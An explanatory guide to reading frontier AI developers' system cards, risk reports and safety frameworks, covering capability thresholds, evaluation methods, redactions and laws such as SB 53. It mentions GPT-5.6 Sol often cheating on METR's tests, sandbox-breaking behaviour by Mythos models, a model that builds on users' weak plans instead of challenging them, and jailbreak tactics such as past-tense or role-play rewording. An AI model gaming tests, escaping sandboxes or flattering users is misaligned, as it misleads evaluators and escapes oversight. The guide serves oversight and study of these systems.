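# How to read the safety and risk reports of frontier AI developers

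## What are safety and risk reports, and who requires them?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). When one of these companies releases a model, it usually publishes a document about the model's dangers. The document covers whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, how often it goes along with harmful requests, and what the company has done about these dangers. The companies also publish standing safety policies, periodic risk assessments, accounts of things that went wrong, and studies of how people use their products.

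Nearly all of this reporting is self-assessment. The company picks the tests, runs most of them, interprets the results and then decides whether they should prevent the release of a product it wants to sell. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. Outside bodies also test some models, and the law now requires some of the documents, but the company still writes the report on its own models.

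### The types of document

Companies use the names of these documents differently. OpenAI and Anthropic use "system card" for the document they publish with a model to report its capability tests, safety tests and safeguards. Google DeepMind publishes "model cards", which, according to its *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), should give essential information on a model, including its known limitations and safety performance. For its frontier model Gemini 4 Argon, Google published a short model card and a much longer safety report, which contains most of the evidence.

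| Document | Who writes it, and when | Main readers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Developer, at release | Customers, the public | Describe a model, its uses and its limits in brief |
| System card | Developer, at release, often revised later | Researchers, journalists, the public | Report the tests and safeguards for one model or family |
| Risk report | Developer, every few months | Researchers, policymakers | Argue how much risk all the developer's models pose together |
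| Safety framework | Developer, as a standing policy | Regulators, the public | Fix which abilities call for which precautions |
| Incident report | Developer or outside investigator, after an event | Regulators, affected parties, the public | Explain what went wrong |
| Usage study | Developer, at irregular intervals | Researchers, the public | Describe what people do with the products |
| Confidential report | Developer, when a law or code calls for it | A regulator | Give the authorities material that the public does not see |

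Anthropic's risk reports cover every model the company has at the time. It also publishes a system card with each release, which explains how the new model changes the assessment in the latest risk report. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that risk reports come out every three to six months and that the first one is 104 pages long. The August 2026 report covers Anthropic's models and actions as of July 15, so it predates the release of Fable 5.1 on September 1.

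One judgement can therefore be spread over several documents. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as "low", up from "very low". The card attributes the change in one sentence to recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests, and refers the reader to the August risk report for the argument. That report also has gaps, as the public file linked from the card has "Redacted" in its name.

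Cards also change after publication. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, and two days later corrected model names on several figures and the effort setting for one benchmark result. OpenAI made a more substantial change to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, expanding on the limits of its alignment tests and adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anyone who quotes a card should note the version.

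Some models have no full card. On OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, the entry for GPT-6.1 Terra is an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card, so a reader needs to read both.

### From the model card to the long system card

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019. *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read*, a blog post from the week after Claude 4's release, describes the original idea as a standard way to learn about a model's architecture, training data, limitations and performance, much like a nutrition label. The post complains that competition has led developers of leading models to keep the architecture to themselves and write mostly about safety testing.

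The Fable 5.1 card fits that description. Anthropic describes the training data in a couple of paragraphs as a proprietary mix of public web text, other datasets and synthetic data. The tests take up most of the remaining two hundred or so pages.

Much of the new content came from a second kind of document, the safety framework, in which a company promises to test its models for particular dangers before release. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write a framework, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies came to report the results of the promised tests in their system cards.

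Practice is still very uneven. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers, it listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI but none for the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Published reports also vary greatly in length. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in spring 2025, was six pages long. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's card of late 2025 at 150 pages in *Claude Opus 4.5*, and counted 319 pages for the card of June 2026 in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The contents list of the Fable 5.1 card runs to page 210. For Gemini 4 Argon, Mowshowitz gives 14 pages for the model card and 217 for the safety report.

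The length of OpenAI's cards is harder to measure because the company publishes them as linked web pages, but they are shorter than Anthropic's. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called that model's card "stingy" after reading two from Anthropic. Both companies' most recent cards date from November 2026. OpenAI's cover GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Anthropic's cover Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Length is a poor guide to what a reader will learn. Mowshowitz found the 217-page Gemini report frustrating because it often gave scores with no way to tell what they meant. He had a similar objection to the 150-page Claude card, where he found that Anthropic withheld the results of several tests it described as informative.

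### Threshold, test, safeguard, residual risk

A safety framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk without removing the ability from the model. Residual risk is the danger the developer thinks remains with the safeguards in place. A case in the Fable 5.1 card illustrates the whole sequence.

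Anthropic calls the threshold CB-1. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a known type of chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. That is a statement about what would happen in the world, and nobody can test it directly. Anthropic therefore uses substitutes, among them ratings by experts who try to plan an attack with the model's help, and three automated tests:

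- On two long tasks about how to acquire a pathogen, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic regards anything above 0.80 as notable.
- On questions about virology that include images, it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts.
- On a task to design DNA fragments that would slip past the screening of companies that sell synthetic DNA, it met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Even the "low concern" level would have required all ten.

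The results are mixed, and no formula combines them. Anthropic concludes that the model's capabilities "may cross the CB-1 threshold" and, as with earlier models, acts as if they do. This is cautious, and it makes the exact scores matter less. The company writes that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching safeguards are already in place.

The safeguards for CB-1 include automatic filters that check conversations as they happen, controls on who can be exempted from them, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. With these in place, Anthropic judges the remaining risk to be low, "but still not negligible", though it doesn't give a number.

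Fable 5.1 then went to the general public with the filters on, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser filters, went only to vetted people and organisations. The filters also hinder legitimate users. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the successor model, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 5.

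A developer can release a model that has crossed a risk threshold. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. High requires the company to have safeguards in place before it deploys a model, and Critical also requires them during development. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card, which rates both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI released them with what it calls its strongest safeguards yet.

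In its December 2025 survey, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. But companies can rewrite their own frameworks. METR surveyed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 with version 3.0. The new version commits the company to making a strong argument that its models are safe. Mowshowitz objected that it has no checkpoint before deployment and that Anthropic itself decides whether its argument is strong. He conceded that when a risk report cannot block a release, its writers have less reason to slant it.

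### What is voluntary and what the law requires

Until 2025, these documents depended on developers' voluntary commitments. At the Seoul summit, Google committed to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be transparent about its risk assessments. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without a model card, and that a spokesperson had been saying for a week that one was "forthcoming". Google then published a six-page card, and one AI governance expert described its safety information as "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", but nobody had the power to rule on whether it had.

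The European Union's AI Act changed that first. Its duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2025). The Act requires every provider of these models to publish only a summary of its training content; safety documentation goes to the authorities. A Code of Practice sets out the details, and companies may sign it to show that they comply. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign, OpenAI had already committed to doing so, and Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty.

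Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must base their decisions to develop and release a model on whether the risk is acceptable. They send their framework and a report on each covered model to the EU's AI Office. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risk. Signatories may remove anything from the summary that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

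California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, puts more weight on publication. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The statute defines a large frontier developer by the computing power used in training and by annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The requirement to comply matters most because it lets the state enforce a company's own policy. The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessment of catastrophic risk. A system card can serve as this report.

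Under SB 53, developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These are not made public. Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Readers therefore have reason to question a redaction that comes with no explanation.

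Anthropic has responded to these laws by keeping two frameworks. It describes its Frontier Compliance Framework as the document for SB 53 and other regulation, and its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The company can more easily drop a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It too permits redactions. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. When a developer claims to comply with it, readers can check the statute for what the company must publish, when the requirements begin, and what the company may leave out.

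## How is a safety claim checked against its evidence?

A law can make a developer publish its conclusions about risk, but readers still have to work out for themselves whether the evidence supports them. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, proposes taking each claim separately and checking it in a fixed order. A simpler version of his procedure has seven steps:

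1. Write the claim down as one sentence that names the model, the version and the danger. Summaries often pack two claims into one sentence.
2. Decide what type of claim it is, since that determines what evidence to look for.
3. Find the threat: who would do the harm, and what the model would contribute.
4. Find the test that the developer used as a substitute for that threat.
5. Find the result, and what the developer compares it with.
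6. Find the passage where the developer explains why this result leads to this conclusion.
7. Ask which result would have led to a different conclusion.

Suppose a developer concludes that its model poses little danger to computer networks because it solved only 30% of a set of hacking exercises. The developer has stated the claim, the threat, the test and the result, but hasn't explained why 30% means little danger or whether 60% would have changed its conclusion. Readers can easily miss these gaps in a long report with pages of scores.

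### Five types of claim

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) divides safety claims into five types. It argues that NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, should demand more evidence from researchers who make such claims. The table adapts the paper's examples. A red team is a group of people who try to make a model do harm, a jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and a reward model is a second model that scores answers during training.

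| Type of claim | Example | What an outsider needs to check it | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | Prompts, judging method, scoring rules, model version | Prompts, instructions to raters, reason for the pass mark |
| Alignment reduction | Training cut toxic answers by 80% | Training settings, reward model, test pipeline, the model before training | Reward model and test pipeline |
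| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no help with weapons above the threshold | Test protocol, the threshold and the reason for it, scope of the tests | Protocol and reason for the threshold |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | Jailbreaks, the model's written principles, scoring rules, model version | Jailbreaks and scoring rules |
| Risk-card summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear method, and testers from outside the company |

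"The model refused 94% of the prompts" describes what happened in a test. It becomes a judgement when the developer uses it to argue that the model is below a threshold, that its safeguards are adequate or that it is ready for release. Vishwarupe and colleagues think such a judgement needs more evidence than a bare number, but that in current practice it gets less. Anyone can rerun an ordinary image-recognition benchmark, because the code and the test set are public, while developers usually report a red-team result about weapons in a paragraph of prose. Vishwarupe and colleagues graded the types of claim themselves, drawing on two published transparency ratings.

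In *From Claims to Compliance*, a study for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Mahule examined 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment and judged 38.1% of them well supported (margin of error 33.5% to 42.8%) and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish a model, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project. These are not frontier system cards, so the 26.3% figure can't be used to judge Anthropic or OpenAI. The study is better evidence that safety claims are harder to verify than other claims in the same documents.

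### A claim about novel weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. In the system card's summary, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel ones.

That sentence contains two claims, one about CB-1 and one about CB-2. The more important one to check is that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2, because if Anthropic is wrong about that, it has underestimated a serious danger. A mistake about CB-1 would matter less, since Anthropic applies the CB-1 safeguards anyway. The CB-2 claim is closest to a red-team summary, so the things to look for are the test protocol and the reason for the threshold.

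In the card that Mythos 5.1 shares with Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines a CB-2 model as one that could replace the scarce expertise a well-resourced team needs to develop a new weapon. With the model's help, the team could do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. The definition contains no number. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the policy changes since the previous risk report, so it helps to check that cards from different months use the same definition before comparing them.

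Anthropic argues for its conclusion partly by comparison. Across the tests, Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1, and it did not improve on "several of the weaknesses" that had ruled out CB-2 for that model. The word "several" leaves open whether it improved on the others. Opus 5.5 also went through its own tests, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the outside evaluators. But the comparison depends on the case for Mythos 5.1, so checking it also requires reading that model's card.

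Anthropic used two automated tests for CB-2, both developed with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model studies measurements of biological sequences, predicts how others will perform and designs new ones. Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in the field. Mythos 5.1 beat the 75th percentile of these people at design and the 90th at prediction, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human at prediction. In the other test, which had no human comparison, the model predicts whether altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will still assemble properly. Mythos 5.1 beat Anthropic's threshold, the score of a specialised protein model.

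Anthropic calls these two tests "necessary but insufficient" indicators of dangerous ability. A model that fails a necessary test probably lacks the ability, so a failure would have supported Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 belongs below CB-2. The model passed both tests, which doesn't establish whether it has the ability, so Anthropic needs other evidence for its conclusion.

Experts who worked with the model rated its help with planning an attack on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any model a 4. These ratings are the most direct link between a result and the CB-2 threshold, because that threshold is about replacing world-leading experts. The link is weak, though. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable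 expert, and a third gave it 0.

Another exercise fits the conclusion less well. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the teams included a specialist in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic ran the exercise with Frontier Design Group, and both agree that generalists "largely overcome the expertise gap" in this scenario. This is some evidence that the model can partly replace scarce expertise. However, the specialists kept a modest edge by spotting technical details, and the exercise tested only a defensive plan on paper.

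Anthropic bases its decision on four weaknesses that it considers disqualifying:

- The model rarely produces ideas that reviewers consider new.
- It has poor strategic judgement, and builds on a user's weak plan instead of challenging it.
- It sometimes misreports what a scientific paper found, although it almost never invents the paper.
- It gives estimates without saying how uncertain they are, and ignores practical limits such as laboratory space.

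Anthropic observed that users who know how to challenge the model tend to catch its errors, while others carry them forward. This observation provides the sixth step of the procedure. A team that used the model because it had no expert would still need one to correct the model's errors.

The argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on judgement as well as on data from expert ratings and tests. Anthropic judged that four weaknesses outweigh two strong test results and the crop exercise, and it gives examples of the errors but not how often each kind occurred. It also suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in the version its red team used, an earlier one with the usual refusals removed. If so, the exercises exaggerated the weaknesses that keep the model below the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that this modestly reduces its confidence.

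For the seventh step, the conclusion would presumably have changed if a panel of experts had all given the model a 4. Anthropic doesn't specify how many 4s would be enough, or how much the model's judgement would have to improve before it no longer counted as disqualifying.

### Arguing from an earlier model

The case for Mythos 5.1 in turn refers to Mythos 5, released in June. Anthropic had already considered Mythos 5's weak ideas and poor strategic judgement disqualifying, and it concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not significantly improved on them. A reader who starts with Opus 5.5 therefore has to go back through two earlier models to find the original reasoning.

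Anthropic often supports a safety claim by comparing the model with a more capable or equally capable one. In May, it concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. For Sonnet 5, it relied on the model being less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research. In July, it described Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5. This approach saves work and makes sense for a company that releases a model every few weeks.

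If an older model is below a threshold and a newer one does no better on any relevant ability, the newer one is below it too. A finding that the newer model is "only modestly different" is weaker evidence, because that model may be somewhat better, and several modest gains can add up to a large one. Anthropic found modest gains from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, and then a modest difference between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. To judge whether these changes matter, a reader needs to know how far below the threshold Mythos 5 was.

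Small gaps between scores can also come from how the test is run. On one set of virology questions, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After Anthropic updated the way it runs the test, the order reversed, with Opus 5 at 0.55 and Mythos 5 at 0.59. Anthropic sensibly doesn't consider these shifts meaningful, but then a gap of similar size between two other models isn't meaningful either.

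Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepts the comparison with Mythos 5 only if someone has confirmed that a lower price and higher speed don't change the answer. A cheaper model lets an attacker make more attempts for the same money, even if each attempt is no better. He also asks why Fable 5 needs stricter biology filters than Opus 5 if the two models are so similar. Anthropic applied the same expanded biology safeguards to Opus 5.5 as to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so the question doesn't arise for Opus 5.5.

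According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and the company considers its safeguards just as robust. The drop could mean that the filter now stops fewer harmless requests, which would fit the company's claim, or that it lets more harmful ones through. To tell which, a reader needs separate results from attempts to get past the filter.

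The test results changed for Mythos 5.2, released in November, but the conclusion stayed the same. Mowshowitz quotes the biology results from its card. Anthropic again gave teams 16 hours to work on a scientific problem with the model. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the results without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 thought they could not have finished in time without the model. However, no team's report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" much like those of earlier models.

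Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but he wants to know what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold, and he doubts that the method will give advance warning of the model that crosses it. The feasibility score would be an obvious candidate for that number. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is at least defined by a number, a doubling in the pace of progress, so outsiders can use figures to dispute claims about whether a model meets it.

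### The missing step from result to safety

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed the tests for biological and cyber dangers that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published. His main criticism was that the companies reported results, often strong ones, and then declared their models safe enough without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

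OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or substantially beat human experts on three of the four biology tests it reported. Stein-Perlman found no explanation of why these results left the model below the company's threshold. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind reported scores on six multiple-choice tests with no human comparison, so readers could not tell whether the model was weaker than an expert or whether that mattered. He conceded that DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest that the model was safe in that respect, but the company still didn't specify what would have changed its conclusion.

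His example from Anthropic was an argument by difference that didn't work. Anthropic had repeatedly observed that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but it thought Opus 4 might have dangerous capabilities, and a model can be weaker than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. The argument works only if the model used for comparison is itself below the threshold.

Stein-Perlman also thought that the companies were underestimating their models because their tests did too little to bring out the models' full abilities, a problem called weak elicitation. Meta had used some cyber tests to rule out dangerous capabilities. When other researchers repeated them with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. METR got 0.51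 from a Claude model on a set of research tasks where Anthropic had got 0.21, though Anthropic had warned that the scores were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that he had picked these cases, because the companies published too little for a systematic analysis.

One of his readers objected by asking who decides what counts as a good evaluation. Another defended very demanding thresholds, arguing that tests leave out much of what makes a model useful in practice, such as keeping track of a long project and learning from it, so a high score would be weak evidence of danger. Anthropic takes a similar view of Mythos 5.1 when it weighs the experts' complaints against the automated results. The second objection is good, but a developer who accepts it can no longer treat those scores as the main evidence and has to show in some other way that the model falls short of dangerous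 capability.

Anthropic's later cards address part of the criticism. For Mythos 5.1, the company sets a threshold for each automated test, above which it considers the result notable, and explains how the task in each CB-2 test relates to the threat. It compares the model with people on some of the tests, publishes the scale its experts used and shows the spread over eight attempts. It also names the weaknesses that decided its conclusion. It criticises its own DNA-screening test, because a good score may not mean that the design would work, and plans to drop it.

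It is still unclear what would change the company's conclusion. Mythos 5.1 scored above the notable mark on both CB-2 tests, and the conclusion stayed the same. Not every company has made the improvement, either. Mowshowitz's complaint about unexplained scores in the Gemini 4 Argon report is much the same as Stein-Perlman's about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Why developers withhold detail

Developers have reasons for leaving information out of their public reports. According to Samadi, OpenAI's framework lets the company redact or summarise results and safeguards to protect safety or its intellectual property. A full account of a biological red-team exercise could serve as instructions. Anthropic removed many of its internal measures of research speed, which it calls sensitive, from the public version of its August risk report.

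Secrecy can also make a test more reliable. Dyno's sequences are unpublished, so Anthropic has high confidence that its models were not trained on them. If Dyno released them so that outsiders could repeat the test, the sequences might end up in the next model's training data and inflate its score.

These reasons justify withholding prompts, protocols and attack plans, but they are less convincing as a justification for the gaps in the CB-2 argument. Anthropic could publish how often Mythos 5.1 made each kind of error, or which expert ratings would have changed its conclusion, without helping anyone build a weapon.

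Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a compromise for evidence that is too dangerous to publish. Reviewers would examine it in confidence, and researchers would publish a summary and explain what they left out. If even that is impossible, researchers could still describe their work, but they could not use it to claim that a model is below a threshold. The proposal covers conference papers, so it wouldn't bind a company writing a system card, though it would be a demanding standard for one. Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026 with a technical report, a risk assessment and independent evaluations, as an example of the most cooperative disclosure available. They found that Anthropic had still redacted key sections of the risk report, and that outsiders could not reproduce the evidence behind the safety claims.

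Samadi gives each claim two separate ratings. The first is a score for how well the developer documents the claim. It adds up eight categories, with safeguards and residual risk weighted most heavily. He gives partial credit for a redaction if the developer explains it, and little or none for something the developer doesn't report. The second is a label of high, medium or low for how much confidence the evidence deserves. The weights are his own rough choices, but keeping the ratings separate prevents a well-organised document from passing for strong evidence. By his definitions, the CB-2 claim for Mythos 5.1 deserves medium confidence. Readers can inspect the methods, and an outside group took part in one of the exercises, but much of the underlying evidence remains inside Anthropic.

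## What can a test score show about a dangerous capability?

Many safety claims rest on a test score, such as 59% on a set of virology questions. A model with that score might help someone make a weapon, or it might just be good at picking answers from a list. To tell which, a reader has to know what the questions were like, how the developer graded the answers, how hard it tried to get good answers out of the model, how many times it ran the test, and how well people do on the same questions.

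*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist of 28 criteria, in six categories, for what developers should disclose about such tests. Twenty-three experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies commented on it. The checklist covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) on chemical and biological dangers, though much of it also applies to tests of hacking or AI research.

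| Category | What the developer should disclose |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test is about, the scores that would signal or rule out the ability, a sample question |
| Construction and grading | Number and format of questions, origin of the answer key, who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and computing time |
| Performance | Average and best scores, number of runs, margin of error, results under other conditions |
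| Baseline | Who the human test-takers were, how they did and under what conditions, or another comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, expected progress, time for review, disagreements |

STREAM only measures how well a developer reports a test. A badly designed test can get full marks if the report includes enough information for readers to see what is wrong with it. The information has to be in the developer's own report, so a human result that appears only in the benchmark's original paper doesn't count. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can still get credit by showing it to an outside body that publicly vouches for it.

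### Three reports from 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two researchers separately graded each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied, but only one did the first round of grading for Gemini. All three then met to settle disagreements, and they sent their grades to the companies for comment. They also recorded the best grade any test in any report earned on each criterion.

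By that generous measure, the reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met 8. The study probably counts 23 criteria rather than 28 because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders. The accounts of individual tests scored much lower. OpenAI's account of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and its account of a set of long biology questions met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

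No report met the other seven criteria. The reports most notably lacked sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a concrete statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion. Other gaps would be easy to close, because one company already disclosed what another left out. For example, Google DeepMind gave margins of error for its virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no margins of error.

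All three researchers had helped write the STREAM checklist, and they acknowledge that others could reasonably grade the reports differently. The reports came out before the checklist did, so the companies could not have followed it. But these were among the most detailed reports available at the time, so the results probably overstate how well the industry reports.

No one seems to have published a similar comparison of 2026 reports, so it is unclear how many of the seven gaps remain. Some reports have improved, including Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, but a few good examples don't show what has happened across the industry.

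### Questions and grading

Anthropic's report on Opus 4 included a private set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions". Reed and colleagues could not tell from the description whether the questions asked for facts or for a plan, or whether a good answer was a summary or a detailed protocol. A model that can recite facts about a pathogen is much less worrying than one that can plan around a failed experiment. A single sample question would have cleared this up, even with the pathogen's name blacked out.

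The format of the questions can also change how two models compare. In its report on o3, OpenAI used an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. The models had to pick one correct answer from a list, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. A reader would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, later tested both models with its recommended method, which requires them to identify every correct answer. On this harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

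SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it. The early version had slightly different questions, which may explain part of the change. Still, the models most likely tied because the easier version was what researchers call saturated, meaning it no longer distinguished between strong models.

Saturation is easy to miss because it can set in well below 100%. If an answer key has mistakes, even a perfect model will lose marks. McCaslin and colleagues cite several biology benchmarks on which scores levelled off far short of full marks. When a clearly more capable new model only ties with an old one, the test may be saturated. Saturation weakens any argument that relies on a new model doing no better than an older one, because the new model couldn't have scored much higher.

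Developers can switch to a harder test, but then they have fewer earlier scores to compare against. MCNAIR, which reviewed the biology evidence for Mythos 5.1, believes the newest of Anthropic's automated tests for novel weapons first appeared in May 2026.

Multiple-choice tests need only an answer key, but for longer answers someone has to decide what counts as correct. Readers therefore need to know the graders' qualifications, how often they agreed, and whether they knew which answers came from a model. Many developers use another AI model to grade answers, which is cheaper, but these models sometimes give higher grades to answers from their own model family. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to say whether they compared the automatic grades with those of human experts.

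Grading can be difficult even when a task has a clear goal. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tests. Its score depended on whether METR counted the cheating as success, and METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

### Contamination

A model may have memorized test questions or answers that were in its training data. On a test of dangerous knowledge, this contamination makes the model look more capable than it is. On a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests, contamination can make it look safer, because it may have learned to refuse little beyond those particular requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that attackers get past this kind of refusal by putting the request in the past tense, translating it or turning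 it into a role-play.

SecureBio takes several precautions with its private tests. It keeps some questions to itself and regularly checks whether models do better on the ones it has shared. It adds canary strings, unique pieces of text that make leaked questions easy to find. It doesn't give developers the solutions, and it reports only overall scores so that developers can't work out which questions to train for. Because the questions are secret, outsiders can't inspect them, as with Dyno's unpublished sequences.

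### Elicitation

A low score doesn't always mean that a model lacks an ability. The model may have misunderstood the prompt, run out of time, lacked a tool it needed or refused to answer. Someone who wants to misuse the model can try to fix each of these problems and keep trying for months after its release. OpenAI acknowledged in its report on o3 that evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities". If testers don't try hard enough to draw out a model's abilities, a dangerous model can look safe, as Stein-Perlman warned, using Meta's hacking tests as an example.

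Testers can raise a score in several ways:

- Give the model better instructions, or break a long task into steps.
- Give it tools, such as web search or scientific databases.
- Let it work for longer.
- Let it try several times and count the best attempt.
- Train it on similar tasks.

A developer's statement that it used "custom prompts and tools" is too vague for a reader to judge whether it tried as hard as an attacker would. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to disclose the limits on time and text length, the prompts if possible, and the data used in any extra training.

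Refusals have a large effect on tests of dangerous tasks. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, one task was to get DNA designs past suppliers' screening tools, much like the test in Anthropic's cards. The ordinary version of the model refused. A version without trained refusals usually found a way past one commercial screening tool, though the method was already known and would be inconvenient in practice. A developer that tested only the ordinary version would have learned about the model's safeguards but not whether the model could do the task.

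Removing a model's refusals can also make it perform worse. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that scored higher on two tests with its safeguards than without them. Developers therefore need to test both versions and state which one produced each score. They should also disclose how the tested versions differ from the one they release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits Anthropic with running its final tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released.

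Results under different conditions help readers judge how much the set-up affected a model's score. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with and without Codex, OpenAI's software that lets a model use tools to work through a task. On a test of biological knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, the model scored about 68% either way, so Codex apparently made little difference, although it might on a longer task.

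### Reproducing a score

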